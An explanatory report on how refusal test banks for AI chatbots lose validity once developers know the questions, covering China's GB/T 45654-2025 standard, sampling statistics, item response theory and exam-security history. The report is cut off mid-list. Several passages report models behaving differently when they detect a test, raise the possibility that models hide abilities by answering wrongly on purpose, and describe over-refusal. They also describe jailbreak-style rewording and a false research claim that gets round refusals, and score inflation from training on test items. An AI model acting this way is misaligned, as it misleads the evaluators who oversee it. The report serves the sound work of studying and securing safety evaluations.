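# Keeping refusal test banks for AI valid after developers have seen the questions

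## What a refusal test bank is and how regulators use one

A refusal test measures how often an AI model declines requests it should decline. The tester draws a set of questions from a stored collection, called the bank, puts them to the model and counts the refusals. The share of questions the model declines is its refusal rate. In China, such a test is part of the review a chatbot goes through before the public may use it. Elsewhere, industry groups run comparable safety tests, such as AILuminate, from the consortium MLCommons.

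The models are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Developers add most refusals late in development by training the model further on sample requests paired with the replies they want. They often also place separate filters on the model's input or output. Neither method is fully reliable. A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, and nobody can yet predict from a model's internals how it will respond to every possible question, so testers ask it questions and examine the replies.

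A good bank takes work to write, and testers want to reuse it. But a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to refuse those specific questions, which raises the score even if the model handles new questions no better. Examination bodies, such as those that run medical licensing tests and language certificates, have dealt for decades with candidates who have seen the questions beforehand. How far their methods apply to AI models depends partly on what a refusal test is meant to establish.

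In this report, an item is a question together with the rule for scoring the answer, and a form is the set of items given in one sitting. A should-refuse item is one the model should decline, such as a request for help inciting ethnic violence. A should-answer item is one the model should answer even though the subject is sensitive, such as a question about the customs of an ethnic minority.

### China's national standard

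The fullest published rules for a refusal test are in the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted it, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write its rules.

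Under the standard, a provider builds two banks for refusals. The should-refuse bank holds at least 500 items and covers 17 risks, with at least 20 items for each. Eight of the risks fall under "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by belief, region, age or health. Much of this is political censorship, and a regulator elsewhere would want a different list, but the banks, samples and pass marks would work the same way if the list covered weapons and fraud instead of subversion.

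The should-answer bank must also hold at least 500 items, with at least 20 on each of 13 topics close to the forbidden ones: China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age, occupation and health. The provider of a specialised model, such as one for tax advice, may leave out topics unrelated to the model's field but must then put them in the should-refuse bank. Both banks must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output it generates.

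The standard requires providers to update the refusal questions at least once a month. It doesn't set a minimum share to replace, so replacing three questions appears to comply as fully as writing a new bank.

To run the test, an assessor picks at least 300 items at random from each bank, and people judge the model's answers by hand. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the should-refuse items and at most 5% of the should-answer items. If it misses either mark, its output is non-compliant.

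A third bank, for testing generated content, holds at least 2,000 items across 31 risks. These are the 17 above plus 14 that cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The assessor checks the model's answers for all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of them, but the model does not have to refuse any questions to pass.

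| | Should-refuse bank | Should-answer bank | Generated-content bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 500 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
| Coverage | 17 risks, at least 20 items each | 13 topics, at least 20 items each | 31 risks, at least 50 items for each of 17 and 20 for each of the other 14 |
| Minimum sample | 300, with human judges | 300, with human judges | 1,000 with human judges and 1,000 with software |
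| Pass mark | At least 95% refusals | At most 5% refusals | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Place of the pass mark | Appendix B only | Appendix B only | Main text and Appendix B |

Press reports often treat these tests as one. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on firms that coach developers, presents the 2,000 questions and the 95% refusals as parts of one exam. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, discusses the bank of 2,000 under the heading of "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a model to find its weak points. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise disagrees with that description in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, at least for the May 2024 draft of the standard, saying that testers ask plain questions and score the answers without deliberately trying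 to trick the model.

The refusal figures also have limited legal force. The main text says providers must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others, but it attaches no percentage to that rule. The 95% and 5% thresholds are in Appendix B, headed "for Reference" in CSET's translation, and the whole document is a recommended standard. Bit Wise still expected the draft to become binding in practice. It reported that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, said provincial regulators often want more than the written minimum. NetEase recommended that developers show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

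### Why the test needs both banks

If a test had only should-refuse items, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to answer every message with the same apology. A model that does this fails when the test also has should-answer items, because it refuses all of them and the ceiling is 5%. A model that answers everything fails on the should-refuse bank, where it must refuse more than 95%. A model that refuses at random, with the same probability for every question, also fails, because it refuses about the same share of both banks and so can't be above 95% on one and below 5% on the other.

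To pass, a model has to tell the should-refuse questions from the should-answer ones. Suppose that the model in effect scores each question for how objectionable it looks and refuses everything above a cutoff, and that the scores in both banks follow bell curves of the same width. Moving the cutoff then raises or lowers both refusal rates together. For 95% of the should-refuse items to land above the cutoff, it must lie 1.645 standard deviations below their average. For only 5% of the should-answer items to land above it, it must lie 1.645 standard deviations above theirs. The two averages must therefore be at least 3.29 standard deviations apart. If they are closer than that, no cutoff lets the model pass, and the developer has to improve the model's ability to separate the questions.

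How hard the test is to pass depends on the questions. If the should-answer bank is full of mild queries about rivers and festivals, it has so little in common with the should-refuse bank that a crude keyword filter could pass. Questions about the history of a contested region are much more similar to the should-refuse questions. The standard prescribes the topics but leaves the wording to the provider, who has a strong incentive to choose mild questions.

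Some evidence suggests that excessive refusal was a problem for China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In July 2024 the Financial Times journalists Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu reported that the CAC had limited how many questions a model could decline during its tests. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log that quotes their article at length, adds that some companies reject all questions about Xi Jinping.

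Under a 5% ceiling on refusals, a model can refuse every question on one topic and still pass. Suppose a should-answer bank has 500 items, including the minimum of 20 on one topic. A model that refuses only those 20 refuses 4% of the bank. In a random sample of 300 items, it will refuse about 12, while the ceiling allows 15, so it passes in roughly 95 draws out of 100. Similarly, on the should-refuse bank, a model that helps with every request under one of the 17 risks and refuses all the rest will usually pass. A separate minimum refusal rate for each risk would prevent this, but with about a dozen sampled items per risk, the measured rates would be very imprecise.

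### Who writes the questions and who asks them

The provider writes the banks. According to Bit Wise, providers also run the standard's tests or may hire an agency of their choice to do so, though industry insiders said that almost nobody had hired one. A provider that runs the tests itself also marks the results. The provider then submits the banks to the authorities. Because the developer writes the questions, none of them is ever secret from it. At most, the self-assessment shows that a developer has looked for certain failures and can fix them on questions it already knows.

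The regulator does its own testing during "filing", the procedure a public-facing service must complete before launch. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies, sets out the steps. A company collects the forms from the provincial internet regulator, assesses its own model and prepares the documents, including its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens some test accounts with its additional filters on and others with them off. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or the model based on the office's feedback and resubmits. If it passes, the office forwards the case to the CAC, which reviews the documents and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at that level has to file again.

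The difference between the two kinds of account affects what the score means. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that popular Chinese chatbots also block questions and answers through filters outside the model, so a refusal on the screen may not come from the model. Under the standard, "model-generated content" means the model's direct output before any further processing. Someone testing the product would want the filters on, while someone testing the model would want them off, and the same bank can give quite different refusal rates in the two cases.

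Much less is public about the regulator's own questions. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers with experience of the process, and reported in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that it found no official information on what the CAC tests. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to third parties, which they did not name. The sources also contradicted one another on whether provincial offices test models themselves or only pass on the paperwork. The Guangzhou guide suggests that they do test models, at least in Guangdong.

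McMorrow and Hu's informants said officials put long lists of questions to a model in batches, many of them about politically sensitive matters and Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company told them that a special CAC team held the audit in a conference room at its office. The company failed without clearly learning why, asked its peers, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is a single anonymous account, and procedures have changed since 2024, but it shows one way knowledge of a test can spread without anyone stealing the questions, which is that companies that have taken it talk to companies that are about to.

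Outsiders do not know whether the CAC draws on a fixed bank, how large any such bank is, or how often the questions change. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a safety benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts from an institute under the industry ministry, but does not connect it with filing.

Many AI services in China have sat a refusal test. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total since April 2024 to 748. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, so another 497 services completed filing in the first ten months of that year. These figures exclude applications that only call a model already on the register, which go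 through a lighter local registration.

The figures also count only successes, since the government does not publish failures. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again. The number of tests taken must therefore be higher than the number of filings, by an unknown amount. Even if each service was tested only once, any question that the CAC asked every applicant in 2025 was put to 446 services. Providers also repeat their own tests, since the standard calls for a new internal assessment after every important model update. Bit Wise noted that the draft gave little clarity on which updates count as important.

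### From a score to a claim about the model

A model's score on a 300-item form matters to a regulator only as evidence of how the model will respond to the other questions that millions of users will type. Validity here means the soundness of the step from a score on the sampled items to the model's behaviour on all questions of that kind. It is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test more than of the test itself. For example, if a model refused 288 of the 300 questions, the conclusion that it refuses 96% of all such requests could still be false.

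One part of the step is easy to calculate. If a model's true refusal rate is p and the tester picks n items independently at random, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.95 and n = 300, the standard error is √(0.0475/300) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval around an observed rate of 95% runs from about 92% to 97%.

Chance largely determines whether a model near the pass mark passes. The mark allows 15 failures in 300 questions. By the binomial formula, a model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% passes about 57% of the time, one at 93% about 10% of the time and one at 97% about 98% of the time. NetEase's advice to aim for 97% therefore makes statistical sense, whatever its origin. A model with true refusal rates exactly at both marks, 95% on one bank and 5% on the other, passes both in about a third of attempts if errors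 on the two samples are independent.

When a sample covers much of a small bank, the formula overstates the error in estimating the model's score on the full bank. Drawing 300 items out of 500 without repetition, for example, reduces that error to about 0.8 points. The reduction doesn't apply to estimates of the model's score on questions in general, because the bank is itself only a sample of those questions.

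The 1.3 points also leave out most of what can go wrong, because the formula treats the items as a random sample of the questions that matter, and no bank is one. People tend to write the questions that come to mind first. A bank in formal Chinese with one direct question per item gives no information about how a model handles slang, or a user who approaches the subject indirectly over several messages. Bit Wise illustrates this with an invented conversation in which a model first refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then gives the details when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. The same article notes that Chinese chatbots on the market do not fall for anything so simple, but a score on single direct questions still applies only to questions of that kind.

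Items may also resemble one another. If the 300 items consist of 30 groups of ten near-paraphrases, a model that fails on one item in a group will often fail on others, so the sample provides less evidence than 300 independent items would. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the standard error grows from 1.3 points to 2.4.

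Scoring adds another kind of error. The standard's list of defined terms does not include refusal, and real answers are often ambiguous. McMorrow and Hu quote Alibaba's chatbot saying it had not yet learned how to answer a question, which most judges would count as a refusal. A lecture that changes the subject, or a warning followed by half an answer, is less clear. If judges credit a model with a refusal in a third of the cases where it did not refuse, a true rate of 94% is measured as 96%. Adding more items will not correct this, because the error always raises the measured rate.

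Finally, the formula assumes that the model responds to the sampled items as it would to any others. When a developer has trained the model on those items, that assumption fails, and the confidence interval no longer describes the refusal rate on new questions. A model could refuse 99% of a familiar bank and 80% of new questions, and the standard error on the familiar bank would be smaller than before the training.

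### How much an item reveals

A refusal rate counts every item equally. Designers of large examinations usually work with a finer tool, item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of a response from the test taker's level and the properties of the item. The two-parameter version is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

For a refusal test, P is the probability that the model refuses a given should-refuse item, and θ (theta) is the model's general tendency to refuse what it should. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model refuses the item half the time. A blunt request for help with a bombing has a low b because even weakly trained models refuse it, while the same request inside a plausible piece of fiction has a higher b. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the item separates models with θ below b from those with θ above it. With a = 1.5 and b = 0,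 a model at θ = −1 refuses about 18% of the time and a model at θ = 1 about 82%.

θ is a summary, and it can mislead. A model might refuse everything about terrorism and very little about age discrimination, and one number would then describe neither habit. The should-answer bank needs a scale of its own in any case. On a single scale for refusing in general, the model that apologises to everyone would come out as the best of all.

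The formula also yields a measure of how much an item contributes to the estimate of θ. When θ changes slightly, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P). The random variation in a single yes-or-no response has variance P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the item information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is greatest, at a²/4, when the probability of refusal, P, is one half, and it falls towards zero as P approaches 1. Here a is the item's discrimination. An item that a model refuses 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information as an equally discriminating item that it refuses half the time. At 99.9%, the fraction is about 1/250. The standard error of θ, the model's underlying tendency to refuse, is one divided by the square root of the summed information. If a = 1 for every item, 300 items give a standard error of 0.12 at P = 0.5 and 0.58 at P = 0.99.

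An item that every model refuses is the extreme case. It adds a point to every model's score, so it doesn't help tell the models apart. A tester also cannot estimate its difficulty, because the fit to the data keeps improving as the difficulty parameter b decreases.

If two models, one at θ = 3 and the other at θ = 4, are tested on 300 items with a = 1 and b = 0, their expected refusal rates are 95.3% and 98.2%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so a tester could easily miss it. If the items instead have b = 3.5, the same two models refuse about 38% and 62%, a gap of six standard errors. The meaning of a 95% pass mark therefore depends on how difficult the items are, and a provider who writes its own bank can reach it by writing easy ones.

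Easy items are still useful because a regulator mainly wants to check that models meet a minimum standard of safety, not rank them. The next model may fail on a risk that all current models handle well, and a bank that had dropped every easy item would miss that failure. A bank can keep a few easy items for each risk and use most of its space for items near the level where the regulator wants to separate a pass from a fail.

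Those are also the items a developer gains most from knowing beforehand. Suppose that 30 items on a 300-item form have leaked and the developer trains the model to refuse all of them. If the model already refused each one with probability 0.99, its expected score rises by 0.1 percentage points. If that probability was 0.5, the expected score rises by 5 points, for example from 91% to 96%.

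## How scores change once developers have seen the questions

### How questions reach developers

Many safety questions are public from the start, because researchers usually release the ones they write so that others can repeat the work. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety test sets in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% cover only risks defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Anyone can train a model on such a set once it is public. Testers may also release practice sets, which reveal none of the live questions but show developers how the test's writers phrase them.

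A test run through a developer's own servers gives the developer the questions, because the regulator's staff type them into test accounts and the service receives them like any other message. The Chinese national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires providers to watch continuously for malicious input, detect illegal content in users' messages, and act against users who send too much of it, for example by suspending them. A test account that sends 300 should-refuse questions closely fits this pattern.

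Once a service is running, the standard also directs providers to fine-tune the model (train it further on targeted examples) to fix safety problems found by monitoring. A developer who follows the rules could therefore find the regulator's questions in its logs and train on the ones its model got wrong. The standard doesn't prohibit this before launch either. Users can opt out of having their messages used for training, but opting out doesn't stop the monitoring.

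Developers also pass on what they remember from past tests, as the peers whom the Hangzhou company consulted may have done. A developer with logs has every question word for word, while a human candidate partly remembers a few. Even without logs, a developer learns something from its scores if it can submit many variants of a model and keep the best.

Test items can also enter training data by accident. *SORRY-Bench* is a published refusal test, and 37 of its 440 basic prompts turned up in the training data of *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on psychologically informed refusals, because both had drawn on the same public collections. *PsychoSafe* dropped those prompts from its evaluation, but a developer who doesn't check won't know about the overlap. Such overlaps are likely because safety sets borrow from one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists *SORRY-Bench* among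 several sets derived from two older ones, *AdvBench* and *HarmBench*. It also reports that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in *AdvBench* are near-duplicates of another prompt in the set. A developer who has seen one of a pair has largely seen the other, so counting only exact matches understates exposure.

Finally, a developer can pay for coaching. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Telecomlive, that a "cottage industry" of agencies in China was helping AI companies prepare their chatbots for the government's test, much as test-prep schools help students. It is unclear from Telecomlive's account whether the agencies use recalled questions or write their own. This matters because an agency with many clients could ask each one after its audit which questions had come up, then use them to coach later clients. The regulator may not be eager to stop this. Semafor's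 *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which also draws on the Journal's reporting, describes officials who fear that too much regulation would leave China with "second-tier status" behind the United States.

### What known questions do to a score

Let e be the share of items on a form that the developer has seen, q the rate at which its model refuses those items, and p the rate at which it refuses new ones. The expected score is

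score = e·q + (1 − e)·p.

If the developer has trained the model to refuse every item it has seen, q = 1. To reach the 95% mark, it then needs to have seen a share of

e = (0.95 − p)/(1 − p).

A model that refuses 90% of new questions reaches the 95% pass mark once the developer knows half the form. A model that refuses 80% reaches it when the developer knows three quarters, and one that refuses 93% reaches it at only 29%, so a modest leak matters most for models that are already close to passing. The same formula applies to the should-answer bank, except that training pushes q, the refusal rate on known questions, towards zero. A model that refuses 20% of new should-answer questions gets down to the 5% ceiling when the developer knows three quarters of the form.

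These are averages, and individual results vary by chance. On a 300-item form that allows 15 failures, a model with p = 0.9 and no known items passes about once in 800 attempts. With half the items known, it passes about 57% of the time, and with 60% known, about 86%.

The share of the test form that a model already knows, e, cannot be determined from a single score. A model that scores 95% may refuse 95% of all such questions, or it may refuse only 80% of them but already know three quarters of the form. Statistical tests for foreknowledge check the pattern of responses for signs of it. A more direct method is to ask new questions and see how far the score drops, but the size of the drop depends on how much the new questions resemble the old ones.

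### Memory, surface cues and real improvement

Training on test items can change a model in three ways. The model can memorise an item, which raises q but leaves p unchanged. It can learn surface cues, such as alarming words, which also raises p, but only on new questions that contain the same cues. Or it can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the only change a regulator hopes for and raises p even on questions with quite different wording.

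In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied memorisation in a controlled experiment, though on mathematics rather than refusals. They trained small language models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition problems into the training text. With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the uncontaminated ones, which solved almost none of the problems.

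That result is clear, but it covers only small models. The largest had 344 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while commercial chatbots have many billions. Models that small can solve hardly any competition problems to begin with, so the extra copies had little skill to improve. A larger model might learn something useful from the same exposure.

Two of the other findings suggest that refusals may be easier to memorise than solutions. When the researchers made the models' choice of words more random, the models stopped reproducing memorised answers accurately, and long answers failed sooner than short ones. A refusal takes only a sentence or two and can be the same every time. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, but developers add most refusals late, so less training follows. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test refusals, so this is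 a guess.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes excessive refusal to harmless phrases that occur in harmful safety-training prompts. The model learns to treat these phrases as cues to refuse, whatever the request. The opposite failure, answering a harmful request that lacks such cues, is more worrying for a regulator. When Golchin and Wetter reworded *AdvBench* prompts to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful intent, the average share of harmful answers across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. This doesn't show how many of the models had trained on *AdvBench*, because a model that had never seen the set but relied on the same words would have failed in the same way.

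Training can even make a model worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The tuned model in *PsychoSafe* did well on prompts similar to its training data. It was also tested on 200 unsafe prompts from another published set, *XSTest*, that share their sentence patterns with harmless ones. It refused only 17% of them, compared with 59% for the original model.

Some evidence also points to real improvement. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 40,000 prompts asking for political manipulation or propaganda. Its refusal rate on test prompts of that kind rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers also fell from 26.26% to 0.14% on three general safety tests that the training did not target, a drop that memorising political prompts can't explain. But the model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in *XSTest*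 rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the gain may have come from a readiness to refuse anything. The researchers say they can't separate this effect from real improvement.

The researchers got a better result by adding to the training data pairs of prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On new pairs, the model's refusals of should-answer prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while its refusals of should-refuse prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Under the bell-curve model, in which passing the Chinese test takes a separation of 3.29 standard deviations, the two kinds of prompt were about 1.8 standard deviations apart before and 2.9 after. The model had become better at telling them apart but would still have missed the 95% mark. The results may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same program, WildGuard, to filter the training examples and to judge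 the refusals.

### Training on the test bank

The Standardization Administration of China's standard encourages developers to train on a bank of questions. Section 5.1 requires providers to make safety one of the main measures of quality during training. It suggests, for example, building a bank of risk questions, keeping it up to date, using it to optimise the model, and retesting the model after each optimisation or update. Assessors check the training records to see that the provider has taken steps like these.

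Training a model on the bank makes sense as a safety measure. The standard defines the bank as questions that can make the model produce risky output, so the bank is a list of known faults, and leaving them unfixed just to preserve the test would be perverse. The study by López-Ávila and colleagues suggests that a model can apply what it learns from such a bank to new questions, provided the bank also teaches it what to answer.

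Retesting a model on questions it was trained on can overstate how much safer it has become. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the questions in the bank and 80% of new ones. The developer trains it on the bank, after which it refuses all of the bank and 88% of new questions. A retest on the same bank shows a gain of 20 points, but the refusal rate rose by only 8 points on new questions. The retest would have shown the same 20 points if the model had learned nothing except the answers to the bank's questions.

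The standard does not require the training bank to differ from the banks used for the refusal test. The training bank in Section 5.1 contains questions that cause trouble for the particular model, while the should-refuse bank contains questions that any model should decline. A question can easily belong to both, so the provider may train on its should-refuse questions and then draw its test sample from them.

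The drafters did call for separation elsewhere. For example, people who label training data may not review their own work, and providers must keep the systems that train a model apart from those that serve it to users. Under a similar rule for questions, a provider could train on one part of its bank and retest on the rest, which would preserve nearly all of the safety benefit. The provider would have to divide the bank by source or theme, because a random split would leave near-duplicates on both sides. Even then, it could still write easy questions for the part it reserves for retesting.

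Whether a coaching agency does any good depends on the same distinction. An agency that writes fresh questions and teaches a model where the limits lie raises p, while one that sells recalled questions mostly raises q.

### Scores on published and new questions

If developers have tuned their models to published questions, the models should do worse on new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested this on ten guard classifiers, the separate filters that decide whether a message is safe. He used 1,300 prompts from published sets and 145 that he had written for the study. All ten classifiers did worse on the new prompts. The gaps he lists range from 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest, classifying 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

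The new set has a smaller share of harmless prompts, which can lower a filter's score even if the filter never trained on the published set. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A permissive filter does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones, so this difference alone lowers its score on the new set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, for instance, got 97.3% of all harmless prompts right and 21.8% of all harmful ones. At those rates, it would score about 51% on the published set and 27% on the new one, a gap of 24 points. The actual gap was 26 points, leaving only about 2 points that exposure could explain.

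For Qwen3Guard-8B the same calculation gives a gap of only 3 points, so something else must account for the remaining 54. Exposure and difficulty are both possible causes. The published prompts tend to be blunt, while many of the new ones put a harmful purpose in an ordinary business or research setting. On the business prompts, the filters were wrong 96.8% of the time. Young accepts that his data can't prove contamination. To isolate the effect of exposure, a study would need new prompts that are as blunt as the old ones and include the same share of harmless prompts.

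A more recent comparison has a similar weakness. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested current filters and general-purpose models on published sets and on a private set belonging to their company, Reflection. They used F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Many models scored above 95% on several of the published sets. On the private set, the best model, Reflection's own, reached about 89%, and the other specialised filters were more than ten points behind. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that the published sets are now too easy to show differences between strong filters. The private set could simply be harder, so the gap in scores may have nothing to do with developers having seen the published questions.

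Published refusal tests can still help show which of two models is safer. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' results on existing refusal tests with their results on freshly generated prompts. Models' average scores across the existing tests had a correlation of about 0.73 with their results on the new prompts, while correlations for individual tests ranged from roughly zero to 0.68. But correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. If exposure added ten points to every model's refusal rate, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, and a 95% pass mark would let through models that refuse only 85% of new requests.

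### Recognising the style of a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, even if it wasn't trained on any of the items. Test questions tend to look alike. They are often a single blunt request with no history and no apparent reason for asking, while real conversations are usually messier.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind it was reading. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. On *StrongREJECT*,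 a published refusal test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the transcripts as tests at least 90% of the time, however the researchers worded the question.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, but a model may not consider the matter unprompted during a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper bound. Even that bound holds only if the models didn't hide the ability by deliberately giving wrong answers, which nobody has checked.

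Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests is sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 smaller open models on a similar task. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for humans. When test-like formatting appeared equally in tests and in real use, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at the task dropped to about chance. These models had been recognising the layout of test questions, so they could still identify a test if all its items had that layout.

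Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful prompts from *HarmBench*, with and without a statement that a grader would assess the answer. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain prompts and 13.2% of those with the statement. That drop is about the gap between a 90% refusal rate and the Chinese pass mark of 95%. However, telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance further, to 12.2%. The models may have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, whether or not it mentioned a test.

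Replacing every item on a form reduces e to zero, but a model can still recognise the test if the new items are written in the same style as the old ones. In that case, p may overstate how often the model would refuse the same requests from an ordinary user.

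## Limiting how often each question is used

The usual defence against leaked questions is to limit how many people see each one. Stocking (1993) notes in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* that, with paper tests, examination bodies restrict how often they reuse a form and how often a candidate may retake the test. Computers made this harder because candidates could book a test on almost any day, so those who had just taken it could talk to those who were about to.

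### Why adaptive tests overuse their best items

After every answer, a computerised adaptive test updates its estimate of the candidate's level, θ, and then usually picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. This makes the test much shorter, but the program keeps choosing the same items. Because an item's information is a²P(1 − P), an item with a discrimination of a = 1.5 gives 2.25 times as much as an equally difficult one with a = 1, so the program picks it first. Every candidate also starts from the same estimate, and so gets the same first item unless the program adds some randomness.

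Meanwhile, much of the bank goes unused. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) report that in a simulated 20-item mathematics test with a bank of 360, at least one item appeared in every sitting, while 61% of the bank never appeared. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, point out that such uneven use wastes the money spent on writing the unused items and makes the popular ones easier to share.

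The problem is worse in tests that only decide between pass and fail. Huebner (2012), in *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection*, explains that these tests often choose the items that give the most information at the pass mark, whatever the candidate's level. Without controls, everyone gets the same most informative items in the same order. A regulator who shortened a refusal test this way would show nearly every developer the same questions, which would also be the ones developers gain most from knowing beforehand.

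### The 1994 GRE episode

The best-known failure of this kind involved the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools, mainly in the United States. Its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced a computer-adaptive version in November 1993. The paper version was given four times a year with new questions each time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), while the computer version was given almost every day without a complete change of questions. In May 1994, ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools of questions at once. In fact, it used one pool until the end of September 1994 and then switched to a second, as federal judge Motz (1997) recounts in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*.

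Kaplan, a large test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the adaptive test in the second half of 1994. Four saw the first pool in August. Three more saw the second pool in October and November, and the lists of questions they remembered overlapped heavily. Kaplan then sent the other 15 to sites around the country. It compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use from what the employees remembered, and gave the list to ETS in December. Kaplan estimated that it had collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test.

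ETS suspended the adaptive test for the last week of December, and from February to August 1995 offered it only two or three weeks a month. It began rotating several question pools and sped up work on new ones. It also studied how easily people could memorise questions and how much knowing them raised a score. In January 1995, within weeks of receiving the list, ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, among other claims. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

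Kaplan had shown that cheating was possible but acknowledged in the settlement that it had no evidence any student had cheated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*. Motz also thought a jury could find that Kaplan had exaggerated how easy the exercise was. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, an account by a group critical of standardised tests, cites court papers in which the president of ETS conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. It also quotes an ETS test designer's warning that no amount of exposure control could stop an organised group from memorising items and sharing them. That warning applies to AI developers, since they are organised groups.

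### Capping the exposure rate

An item's exposure rate is the share of all sittings in which it appears. The standard way to cap it is the Sympson–Hetter method, which dates from 1985. The method separates two events: the program selects an item as the best next choice (S), and the candidate actually receives it (A). Since a candidate can only receive an item that the program has selected,

P(A) = P(A|S) · P(S).

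P(S) depends on the bank and the selection rule, but the tester can set P(A|S), the probability of giving the item once the program has selected it. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe how testers find suitable values by simulation:

1. Simulate the test for a large sample of artificial candidates and record how often the program selects each item.
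2. If P(S) for an item is above the ceiling, r, set P(A|S) to r/P(S). Otherwise, leave it at 1.
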